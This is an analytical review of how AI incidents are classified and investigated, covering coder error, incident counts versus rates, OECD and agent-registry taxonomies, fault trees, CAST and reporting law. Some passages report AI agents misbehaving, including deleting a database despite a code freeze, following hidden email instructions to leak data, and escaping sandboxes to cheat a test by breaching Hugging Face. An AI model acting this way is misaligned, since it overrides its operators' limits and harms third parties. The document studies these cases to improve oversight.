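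The researchers acknowledge that the pilot is small. They revised the instructions for the AI Act codes using the same 10 incidents on which they measured the improvement, and they plan a larger study with incidents held back for checking. The pilot reasonably supports using the tool to sort incidents, but it can't show that the causal codes are correct, because the reviewers were told to use only the reports the models were given.

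### Three sources of error

Coders can assign the wrong causal code because incident reports lack detail, the categories are ambiguous, or the coders have a stake in the result. Studies of agreement between coders mainly detect ambiguous categories.

Reports that lack detail can even raise agreement between coders. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how two car crashes with different triggers could receive the same technical cause, such as "distribution shift", meaning conditions unlike those in the training data. If the news stories omit what each car detected, two careful coders may well choose that code for both crashes and agree completely. A more precise category would not help, because the coders would not know when to use it. Readers can at least see from GMF's "known" and "potential" marks when a code is a guess.

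Better definitions help with ambiguous categories. In Ergai's experiment, one cause split the coders almost evenly between "failed to correct a known problem" (36 per cent) and "inadequate supervision" (34 per cent). A rule about which code takes priority could settle that. Reporters to the FDA overused a device code called "Other", so the agency advised them to enter "No Code Available" instead when they could not find a suitable code. However, Paeth and colleagues found that better examples and questions reduced the variation between CSET's annotators without removing it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience.

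Bias from coders with a stake in the result is the hardest problem to detect, because two employees of the same manufacturer could agree on every code and both favour the company. Muaz and colleagues argue that the staff who write device reports learn to use cautious phrases such as "may have contributed to", which protect the manufacturer from liability and make a single cause hard to identify.

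The event types offer some evidence that the errors favour manufacturers. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study described by MedTech Dive, researchers used software to find MAUDE reports whose wording suggested a patient had died. Of the 1,000 they read, 23 per cent were classified as injury, malfunction, other or missing instead of death. These errors help the manufacturer because a death attracts more scrutiny than a malfunction.

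That does not establish a motive. A reporter may sincerely believe that the patient died of something else, although FDA requires the "death" classification when the cause is unknown. The study also looked for mistakes in only one direction, and the two glucose monitor deaths that Babic and colleagues examined were misclassified in the other direction. A fairer test would have independent coders classify a random sample of reports with the manufacturer's name removed, then check in which direction their classifications differed from the original ones.

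### Why counts are not rates

Even perfectly coded records would not show how often a cause leads to harm. The number of records is the product of how often people are exposed to a system, how often exposure leads to harm, and how likely a harm is to reach the database. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these three factors for US users who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm.

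| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share of those conversations that went wrong | 60% | 33% | × 0.6 |

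Chatbot incidents rose sixfold and total harm grew, but the estimated risk per conversation nearly halved, so incident counts alone are a misleading measure of how dangerous chatbots became. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, they estimated only a 59 per cent probability that use had risen while the risk per conversation fell.

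Some harms are much more likely than others to enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps: someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the report must then reach the database and fall within its scope. If a dramatic chatbot case has an 80 per cent chance at each step, about 26 per cent of such cases get in. If a biased credit score has a 50 per cent chance at each step, fewer than 2 per cent do. The MIT AI Risk Repository's figure of 51 per cent for intentional incidents therefore doesn't show that half of all harm from AI is deliberate. Deepfake videos, which account for the most common purpose in the same data, are made to be seen, so they are probably more likely to be detected and reported.

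Duplicates distort counts too. The OECD's monitor had 77 records for 2025 that matched the self-harm question. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

*Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* notes that MAUDE does not record how many procedures doctors perform. Comparing the shares of different causes does not make up for this. Suppose strokes make up 30 of 100 reports about one heart catheter and 40 of 400 about another. The first looks worse, at 30 per cent against 10. But if doctors used the first in 10,000 procedures and the second in 5,000, the second has the higher reported stroke rate, at 0.8 per cent against 0.3.

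Coding errors make counts of rare causes even less reliable. If 20 of 1,000 incidents are truly cases of interaction harm, a coder might identify 16 of them and wrongly add about 20 of the other 980 (2 per cent). The database would then show 36 cases, more than half of them wrong.

Trends are somewhat more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when two periods are compared. But the bias often changes for the incidents people most want to track. Once a lawsuit over a teenager's death makes the news, reporters look for similar cases, and families who had never suspected a chatbot may check the phone.

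## Proposed new categories and fields for AI incidents

Coders cannot record a pattern of harm that has no code, even if they agree perfectly. Six proposals from 2025 and 2026 keep fixed categories but add to or rearrange them. The same three questions apply to each proposal: whether a pattern has a code, whether coders can tell it apart from similar patterns, and whether the record can link it to other factors.

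### The OECD's 29 criteria

Perset and colleagues built the OECD's common reporting framework from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal for product recalls and its own incidents monitor. They found 88 criteria, or items of information that might describe an incident, an AI system or a faulty product. They kept ten criteria, such as the country and the people affected, that appeared in at least three sources. They then added 19 others that they considered relevant and the first ten did not cover.

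This method favours what databases already collect. Its second step drew on the same 88 criteria as the first, so it could not add a question missing from all four sources, such as what a safeguard did.

Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. A submitter may leave out the date, the country, and even the name of the AI system.

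The system's relation to the incident is the only mandatory item about cause. Four optional checkboxes, each with room for a short explanation, cover links to wrongful or unintended use, training data, the AI model and the interaction of multiple AI systems. An empty checkbox is hard to interpret because the submitter may have ruled out, for example, an interaction between systems, or may never have considered it.

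### How the OECD relates a system to an incident

The mandatory causal item has six values, which Perset and colleagues divide into direct and indirect involvement:

| Value | Involvement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Direct | A malfunction or wrong output is the primary reason for the incident |
| Contributing factor | Direct | The system played a secondary part |
| Failure to act | Direct | The system missed something it was expected to handle |
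| Overreliance and intentional misuse | Indirect | A user depended on the system too much, or somebody misused it on purpose |
| Human error | Indirect | A developer, operator or user made a mistake |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | Indirect | The system worked as intended but broke the law |

Submitters can choose several values, add their own under "other" and explain each choice. This improves on MIT's entity field, which allows only one value. For the lawyers who filed ChatGPT's invented cases, a submitter could enter both "direct cause" and "overreliance and intentional misuse". The codes would not show that the lawyers filed the false answer because they trusted it, though the explanation could.

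Reliance harm therefore shares a value with a very different kind of case. A physician who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnosis tool is coded the same way as someone who uses face recognition to watch people without their consent. The optional checkbox for wrongful use could separate the two if submitters fill it in.

Reliance also overlaps with human error. The OECD's definition of operator error includes "inadequate monitoring", so the Tempe safety operator would fit under either heading. One of the OECD's examples of user error is almost the reverse of overreliance, because the driver defeats a protective mechanism that was right. A self-driving car detects a coming collision and starts to change lanes, but the driver, who has not noticed the danger, stops it.

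The list has a category for safeguards that fail to act, but no separate one for safeguards that act when they shouldn't. "Failure to act" fits the OECD's example of a fraud detector that misses suspicious transactions. If the same detector froze an innocent customer's account, the submitter would probably choose "direct cause", which also covers a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. A safeguard that acted correctly but still hurt someone would not fit "direct cause", because that category requires a malfunction or a wrong output.

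The checkbox for multiple systems would apply to the team of AI agents that wrote a poor sepsis program, but not to the two hospital programs that exchanged a patient's weight in different units, unless both used AI. Interaction harm often involves ordinary software, a machine or a person, and the framework has no checkbox for those.

### Is anyone using the framework?

Perset and colleagues planned to test the framework by letting people submit incidents to the OECD's monitor. The OECD still describes that submission process as under development. For now, the OECD uses language models to fill in some of the criteria from news articles, but its examples of those criteria do not include the causal relation. The European Commission says that its approach to reporting serious AI incidents seeks alignment with the framework, which is a weaker commitment than adopting its fields.

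There are therefore no submitted reports to show how people use the six values or how often they confuse them. The framework's designers did not expect it to settle questions of cause on its own, and they suggest that further guidelines may be needed to collect information about causes from people with privileged access.

### Who acted in an agent incident?

AI agents can act as well as answer questions, for example by running commands or sending emails. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 public records about such agents as of 5 September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation. The registry also separates harm to a real party from a weakness that somebody only demonstrated.

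Its main causal field, called agency, has four values:

| Agency | Meaning | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | The system took the consequential step | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| AI as target | The AI system was the thing attacked or exposed | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| Human acted on output | A person took the consequential step | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Elicitation only | The source only drew a response from the system | 2 | 0 |

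The value "human acted on output" provides the option that was missing for coding the case in which Israeli police officers arrested a man over a mistranslated Facebook post. But a coder can choose only one of the four values, which is a problem when both a human and an agent act. For example, a manager might glance at an agent's plan and approve it, and the agent might then wipe a server.

Kumar and colleagues mark 113 such borderline records as debatable. Their results imply that these include 65 of the 380 records in which the agent acted (17 per cent) and 48 of the other 107 (45 per cent). The field's values are therefore much less certain where somebody other than the agent might have played the main part.

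The 86 per cent figure does not mean that acting on an AI system's output is especially dangerous. Security researchers often publish a weakness before anyone exploits it, and such disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the 487 records. Only five of those 285 involve real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. Researchers have less reason to report that people might trust a chatbot too much, so cases of reliance tend to enter the registry after someone has been hurt.

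The same problem affects the registry's autonomy codes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8 per cent of those about assistants. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy causes harm, because the two groups of records came from different mixes of sources. Disclosures and demonstrations supplied 76 of the 83 assistant records, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue to give each level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the shares were 45 per cent for fully autonomous systems and 42 per cent for assistants.

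### Cascades and misplaced trust

The registry also uses codes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks. Two of the ten entries in its list for AI agents are close to interaction harm and reliance harm. Kumar and colleagues apply "Cascading Failures" when a fault spreads from its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet. They apply "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" when a person over-relies on deceptive or incorrect output and takes the consequential action.

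Each of these codes contains a causal link, like the value "alarm disabled after false alarms" in the tank example. The trust code covers the bad output, the person's reliance on it and what the person then did. It describes reliance harm better than any other code in the six proposals. The rule does not require an attacker, despite the word "exploitation", so it would fit the case of the lawyers who trusted ChatGPT. The registry might not admit that case, though, because it requires a mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use or retrieval. A coder still has to judge whether the person relied on the output too much, and the rule gives no threshold.

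The cascade code is less useful for interaction harm because it applies only when a fault spreads. It would fit the tank that overflowed after a fan failed, but not the one that two programs filled at the same time, since neither program had a fault. Another OWASP code covers communication between agents, but only if somebody injects, fakes, replays, intercepts or alters a message.

In the registry, 350 records have more than one OWASP code. The dominant code is listed first, but the registry does not show how the codes are connected. Another 36 records have no OWASP code, mostly because they concern perception or planning failures in systems that do not use generative AI. The codes therefore probably exclude many self-driving car crashes, for which investigators have collected some of the best evidence about reliance.

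### How far to trust the registry

One person made or settled the initial labels. A second person then checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no kappa or other measure of agreement. For 175 of the 451 records with OWASP codes, the codes come only from rules applied to other fields, so an error in one of those fields could also make the OWASP code wrong.

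The registry's guardrail fields cover the kind of guardrail, whether the agent or an attacker bypassed it, and what anyone did to fix the problem. There are eleven kinds, plus values for "none" and "unknown", and a coder may enter several. If a source does not mention a guardrail, the coder enters "unknown", since one may have existed without being reported. This rule is sound, but it leaves the outcome of controls unknown for 390 of the 487 records. Kumar and colleagues therefore use these fields to find cases, not to estimate how well guardrails work.

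Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Such a company has a reason to emphasise attacks, and the largest source in the registry is a site that publishes security research. Some of the most useful results, though, concern the 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. They compare these failures with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and find that every test depends on a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's response, so an agent could pass all of them and still delete the wrong files by itself.

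### Causes outside the AI system

Another proposal covers more of what people and organisations did. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, list the information that a mandatory reporting system should collect. Their "mechanism of harm" field has one part for technical factors, such as malfunctions and data poisoning, and another for factors such as weak governance, missing safeguards and misuse. They want reporters to enter every plausible contributing factor, so a report can include both technical and human faults.

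Separating technical from non-technical causes is partly meant to distinguish intentional from unintentional harm, but it doesn't do so reliably. Data poisoning is technical and usually deliberate, while weak governance is neither technical nor usually deliberate. A separate field for intent would work better.

Dixon and Frase do not include a field for reliance. They would leave trust and dependence to an independent investigation agency modelled on the NTSB, which could find out how people had worked with the system. This is sensible because it is hard to establish what an operator believed, but most reliance harm would go unrecorded, since such an agency would examine only significant incidents.

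*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) takes the opposite approach and adds codes for human and organisational causes to ordinary incident records. Two researchers analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and sorted the causes into five groups. An incident could have several:

| Group of causes | Incidents | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 (58%) | No informed consent |
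| Human | 69 (34%) | Over-trusting AI |
| Technical | 25 (12%) | Errors or hallucinations |
| Developer | 10 (5%) | A product designed with a harmful function |
| Governmental | 8 (4%) | A gap in the law |

All of GMF's failure codes would fall into the technical group, which covers only an eighth of these incidents. That comparison exaggerates how much GMF misses, because the sample consists of privacy and ethics cases, such as companies that trained AI on customers' data without asking. The share would be very different in a sample of car crashes. Even so, the researchers found human and organisational causes in public reports, which supports asking coders to record them.

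"Over-trusting AI" is a clear value for reliance harm, but it also covers cases where people were fooled by AI-generated content. In one case, a child protection worker used AI to draft a custody report and did not review it properly. In another, somebody believed an AI-generated fake even though it was labeled as satire. A warning to check the tool's work would help only the worker, because the other person was not relying on a tool to do a job.

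The researchers also list the public's lack of trust in AI as a cause. In their example, more than 56,000 parents opposed AI textbooks in South Korea, which delayed the government's plan. The lack of trust explains the controversy, but not how an AI system harmed anyone.

### A cause field and a trend

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* proposes an "incident cause(s)" field that covers both root causes and contributing factors. Its four values are AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related AI errors. This improves on the basic records in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which have no such field.

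However, the values give little information about why an incident happened. The same taxonomy lists "predictive maintenance failure" as an incident type, so a record could attribute a maintenance failure to a maintenance error. "Human-related AI errors" combines design flaws with poor oversight, which need different fixes. The taxonomy has no value for a conflict between two systems that each worked as specified, and no way to mark a cause as primary or contributing.

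The trend framework that Mengesha and colleagues applied to chatbots and self-harm classifies trends in exposure and harm, and does not code the cause of individual incidents. An analyst starts with a question in a fixed form, asking how many risk events happen in a given period among certain subjects with an opportunity for harm. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm, and classifies the trend. The trend is "escalating", for example, if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling.

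It contributes indirectly to the study of causes. If harm per use rises, something about the system or its use has probably changed, but the classification cannot show what. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not identify new mechanisms of harm.

### When the guardrail does the harm

In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze was a guardrail, and users had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes.

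Now suppose that another company uses an AI monitor to enforce its freeze. Whenever the monitor detects a forbidden change, it restores the previous night's copy of the database. One afternoon it mistakes a burst of customer orders for a forbidden change, restores the old copy and erases the orders. With the registry's fields, a coder might record the two events like this:

| Field | Agent ignores the freeze | Monitor enforces the freeze wrongly |
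|---|---|---|
| Real harm | Yes, lost data | Yes, lost data |
| Agency | Agent acted | Agent acted |
| Guardrail | Code freeze | Code freeze, with automatic restoration |
| Guardrail bypassed | Yes | No |
| Likely repair (not a registry field) | Remove the agent's permission to delete data | Limit what the monitor may undo |

The "no" in the last column is accurate, but it makes it look as if the guardrail held in the second event. Someone counting successful guardrails might include that event. If an engineer responded to both records by making the freeze stricter, the monitor could erase even more orders.

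A real case in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* shows the same gap. A shop's face recognition system wrongly identified a woman as a banned shoplifter. She showed three forms of photo identification, but staff still accused her of theft and told her to leave. The paper cites this case under AI errors, AI bias and over-trusting AI. These labels describe the event well, including the staff's part in it. But none shows that the system was there to protect the shop, so nobody could use the labels to find other cases where security systems harmed innocent people.

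They also cite a retailer whose face recognition led to false accusations, this time under "lack of AI fail-safe measures". The code is reasonable, since better precautions might have protected the customers. But a search for missing safeguards would return this case alongside systems that had none, even though the face recognition that caused the harm was itself a safeguard.

None of the six proposals has a field or value for harm caused by a guardrail. The OECD proposal includes "failure to act", and the registry records whether somebody bypassed a guardrail. Dixon and Frase would list the safeguards that were in place and have investigators identify those that failed to limit the harm. The infrastructure schema has no guardrail field. An analyst using the trend framework could ask how many shoppers a face recognition system wrongly flags each year, but the answer would be a population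 estimate rather than a code on each record.

The OECD's list would need only one more value, such as "protective action", for cases where the system acted to prevent a harm and caused one by doing so. Submitters can choose several values, so they could add "direct cause" when the system had made an error, as the shop's did. If they chose "protective action" without "direct cause", that would suggest the safeguard had worked as designed and still hurt someone.

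Coders should usually be able to fill in such a value, because when a guardrail does the harm, it is usually what the story is about. Any report of the shopper's complaint, for example, has to mention the system that accused her. The registry's 390 unknowns are a reason for doubt, but a guardrail that failed is harder to report, because reporters often don't know which guardrails a company had.

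## Proposals to replace labels with causal analysis

A value such as "protective action" would help researchers find safeguards that did harm, but it would not show what triggered a safeguard or why nobody stopped it. Some researchers think that no list of labels can explain an incident, and want investigators to reconstruct how each serious incident happened and keep the evidence for each step.

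### A framework for AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose such an approach for AI agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They sort causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how a developer built the agent. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.
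- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as a vague request, a tool that is unavailable or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in the agent's behaviour when it observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

In this scheme, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are closest to the harm in the causal chain. One of the paper's examples is a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It might overlook code that already exists (observation) or fail to realise that subscriptions need recurring billing (understanding). It might build its own card form instead of using a safer ready-made one (decision), or leave out error handling (action).

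The paper analyzes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

| Group | What public information shows | What an investigator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding did not catch the malicious email or block the harmful output | Documentation of the defences and a log of changes to them |
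| Contextual | An attacker could put instructions in an inbox that Copilot read | The email and the prompts that Copilot's software built from it |
| Cognitive | Copilot either mistook the instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway | Reasoning traces, which are the steps a model writes out before it acts |

The two possible cognitive errors require different fixes. If Copilot could not distinguish the attacker's text from the user's, engineers could mark the source of each piece of text more clearly. If it could, they would have to change which instructions it follows. GMF can mark a failure as "potential", but it does not specify which record would confirm it.

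Reasoning traces are imperfect evidence, because what a model writes does not always match how it reached its answer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) also argues that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. An investigator should therefore compare the traces with records of what the agent actually did.

Those records also have to be kept until somebody looks for them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They cite Anthropic's default of 30 days for customers' inputs and outputs. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that the company did not detect until late September.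 A 30-day log would have been deleted by then, though Anthropic may keep records of its own tests for longer.

The framework largely leaves out people. Its contextual factors cover tasks, tools and information, but not a user who trusted the agent too much or a manager who removed a check. Fault trees and CAST can both include people.

### A fault tree for a missed patient

Suppose an emergency department uses an AI tool to rate new patients as urgent or routine. The tool rates a patient with a serious infection as routine. The nurse accepts the rating and sends the patient to the waiting area with a monitor attached. The patient gets worse, but somebody has silenced the monitor's alarm. Two hours later the patient needs intensive care.

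Engineers usually draw a fault tree to work out what could go wrong. CSIRO's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, from Australia's national science agency, describes it as a top-down way to analyse the root causes of potential AI risks. An investigator can also build one after an accident:

1. Write the harm at the top.
2. Ask what immediately led to it. Write AND if every item was needed and OR if any one would have been enough.
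3. Repeat this for each item until there is nothing useful left to break down.
4. Mark the items that the evidence shows really happened.

The result for this patient might be:

- The patient's condition worsens without treatment (AND)
  - The patient goes to the waiting area (AND)
    - The tool rates the patient as routine
    - The nurse accepts the rating
  - The monitor makes no sound (OR)
    - Somebody silenced the alarm
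    - The monitor's speaker has failed

An engineer can then list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. The two sets here both contain the tool's wrong rating and the nurse's acceptance of it, and differ only in why the monitor was silent. Preventing either the wrong rating or its acceptance would block both sets, whereas a better speaker would block only one.

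The tree also handles coinciding faults. If somebody had silenced the alarm and the speaker had also failed, neither fault would pass the but-for test. Each still belongs to a cut set, so an investigator would count both as causes, as under Wright's NESS test.

With enough data, an engineer can estimate the probability of each event in the tree. Suppose the tool rates 2 per cent of urgent patients as routine, nurses accept half of those ratings, and the alarm is off for 10 per cent of patients. If these events are independent, the probability of all three is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 urgent patients.

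But busy shifts could affect both the nurse and the alarm. Say a fifth of patients arrive on busy shifts, when nurses accept 90 per cent of the wrong ratings and the alarm is off for 40 per cent of patients. On quiet shifts, nurses accept 40 per cent of the wrong ratings and the alarm is off for 2.5 per cent of patients. The averages have not changed, but the risk is now 0.02 × (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.025), or 1.6 in 1,000. The tree would not show this unless somebody thought to add busy shifts to it.

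### The same case under CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies STAMP, Leveson's control model, to accidents that have already happened. It has five steps.

**1. Collect the basic facts.** The investigator defines the loss (a patient in intensive care), the hazard (a seriously ill patient waits unobserved) and the constraint that should have prevented it (staff must reassess a waiting patient who gets worse). In the timeline, the investigator writes questions instead of verdicts, such as "Why did the nurse accept the rating?" rather than "The nurse failed to check".

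The second step is to draw the control structure. The nurse decides where patients go, using feedback from the tool and the monitor. Managers decide on staffing and equipment, and the vendor designs and updates the tool.

**3. Examine each controller.** For each one, the investigator asks what they did and why it made sense to them at the time. Interviews and records might show this:

| Who | What they did | What they believed | Why |
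|---|---|---|---|
| Triage nurse | Accepted the rating | The tool had considered the patient's falling blood pressure | The screen did not show which measurements were missing |
| Ward staff | Silenced the alarm | Patients rated as routine did not need close watching | The monitor gave about 60 false alarms a shift |
| Managers | Removed the second triage nurse | The monitors would catch any mistakes | Nobody told them that staff were silencing alarms |
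| Vendor | Released the tool without a warning about missing data | A nurse would check every rating | Hospitals did not report wrong ratings back |

The fourth step is to look for flaws in the structure as a whole. Here, each party relied on a safeguard that someone else had weakened. The vendor relied on the nurse, the nurse and the ward staff relied on the tool, and the managers relied on the alarm.

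**5. Recommend changes.** The vendor could show missing measurements on the screen, and the hospital could reduce the false alarms and tell managers whenever staff silence one.

A database might label this case "AI error, overreliance, alarm disabled". The fault tree also shows that the harm required all three. Only the CAST account shows that the tool was one reason staff silenced the alarm. If they had silenced it a year before the tool arrived, the labels would be the same, but changing the tool would not affect whether the alarm was on.

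The table's third column is also the weakest part of the analysis, because it relies on people who know the bad outcome to report their earlier beliefs. Another investigator might draw the control structure differently, for instance by adding the regulator that approved the tool.

### Published uses on AI incidents

Published work on AI incidents mostly uses methods related to these two. In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) proposed using language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, so that researchers could tally them across many incidents. This is much cheaper than an investigation, but the model cannot interview a nurse or request a missing log.

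*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) comes closer to a full analysis. It applies the Management Oversight and Risk Tree method to a crash involving an experimental self-driving system, but its stated aim is to produce a list of causal factors. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses a method from the same family as CAST to find ways advanced AI could cause losses, but it does not investigate accidents that have already happened.

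The methods are still developing. According to the University of Twente's *ReFASE*, the outline of a planned six-month project, fault trees show how events combine but "cannot assess responsibility or harm". The project aims to link them to structural causal models, the kind of equations philosophers use to analyse the example of Suzy and Billy's rocks. None of this work shows whether a fault tree or a CAST analysis prevents more AI incidents than a good set of codes.

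### What the law asks about cause

Four sets of rules now require AI companies to report serious incidents, or soon will, but they differ greatly in what companies must report about the cause.

| Rules | Deadline | What a report covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A likely cause at first, then a root cause in the final report | Draft form; high-risk rules delayed |
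| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Set out in a voluntary Code of Practice | Chain of events and root cause analysis | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A short, plain description and why the event qualifies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Much the same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

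The high-risk form comes from the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that the EU has since delayed its high-risk rules, which presumably also delays when companies must use the form. The guidance does not cover general-purpose models, which fall under a different article of the Act, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The Commission has published a separate form for those models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

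The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires the most detail about cause. Its third draft, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, required companies to describe the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable", the model's outputs, and the factors behind those outputs. The final Code of July 2025 kept these requirements. It includes a question about safeguards that failed or were bypassed, but none about safeguards that caused the harm.

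When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not explained how to do a root cause analysis or what evidence to use. Matias and Zhang wrote in October 2026 that there were no standards for analysing AI incidents. A company could therefore comply by producing either a fault tree or a paragraph that blames the user.

California's law requires less information about cause, and its definition of a "critical safety incident" excludes most harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe four parts to the definition. Two require death or bodily injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other from loss of control. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. New York has adopted the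 same definition.

The hypothetical triage case would probably fall under only one of the four. The EU classifies emergency triage as a high-risk use, so its delayed rules would apply. The other three cover developers of very capable general models, and a hospital tool would seldom be such a model.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to EU regulators. The paper gives it as an example of an incident that was reportable under EU law, although similar ones may not be.

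*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), worked together through a message board to cheat on their test. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which was meant to obtain the answers. OpenAI had missed several chances to notice. In late May, for example, one of its own teams had seen an agent using a message board.

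The label "sandbox escape" would be correct but leave out most of this. The sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents apart, but the message board connected them, so this was partly an interaction harm. The warning in May gave OpenAI time to prevent it. A CAST investigator would ask who received that warning, what they thought it meant, and who could have stopped the tests.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, uses the case to argue for independent investigations. Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The EU received a report, but its rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited, and GovAI thinks they left important questions unanswered.

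The brief makes seven recommendations. Companies would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The message-board activity in May might have counted as a near miss, depending on how lawmakers defined the term. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data. The brief also calls for more reliable ways to tell which agent did what. Finally, GovAI recommends piloting legal protection for early and candid reports, and checking that companies fix what went wrong and share the lessons.

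Before the breach, CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* had already recommended an independent agency to find the root causes of significant incidents, supported by mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. For now, politicians and regulators ask their own questions case by case. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions to OpenAI's chief executive. In November, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such inquiries can uncover facts, but they aren't designed to produce comparable findings.

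### The US steps of October 2026

The US government moved towards incident reporting in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

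The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator, and defines near misses separately. It recommends that companies collect and analyse evidence, verify containment before restarting an agent, and notify the government. Hoefer notes that it also calls for root cause analysis and logs that nobody can alter undetected.

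The definition depends on a causal judgement that can be hard to make. If an attacker's hidden instructions caused an agent's actions, the guidance treats those actions as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident. EchoLeak would therefore fall outside the definition, even though Copilot's own defences also failed. The distinction helps investigators separate an attack from an agent that goes wrong by itself, but it requires somebody to choose a primary cause before the analysis that should identify the causes.

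Two of the three difficult patterns of harm would also be easy to miss. In the triage case, the tool only gave a rating, as the hospital had bought it to do. A guardrail can also hurt somebody without breaking the rules it enforces for its operator.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists evidence collection and information sharing among the subjects for future work.

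### Objections to full analysis

The most obvious objection to replacing labels with causal analysis is the time it takes. Suppose a CAST investigation takes 300 hours and simple coding takes 10 minutes. For 1,200 incidents, roughly the size of the AI Incident Database in 2025, coding would take 200 hours and CAST would take 360,000 hours.

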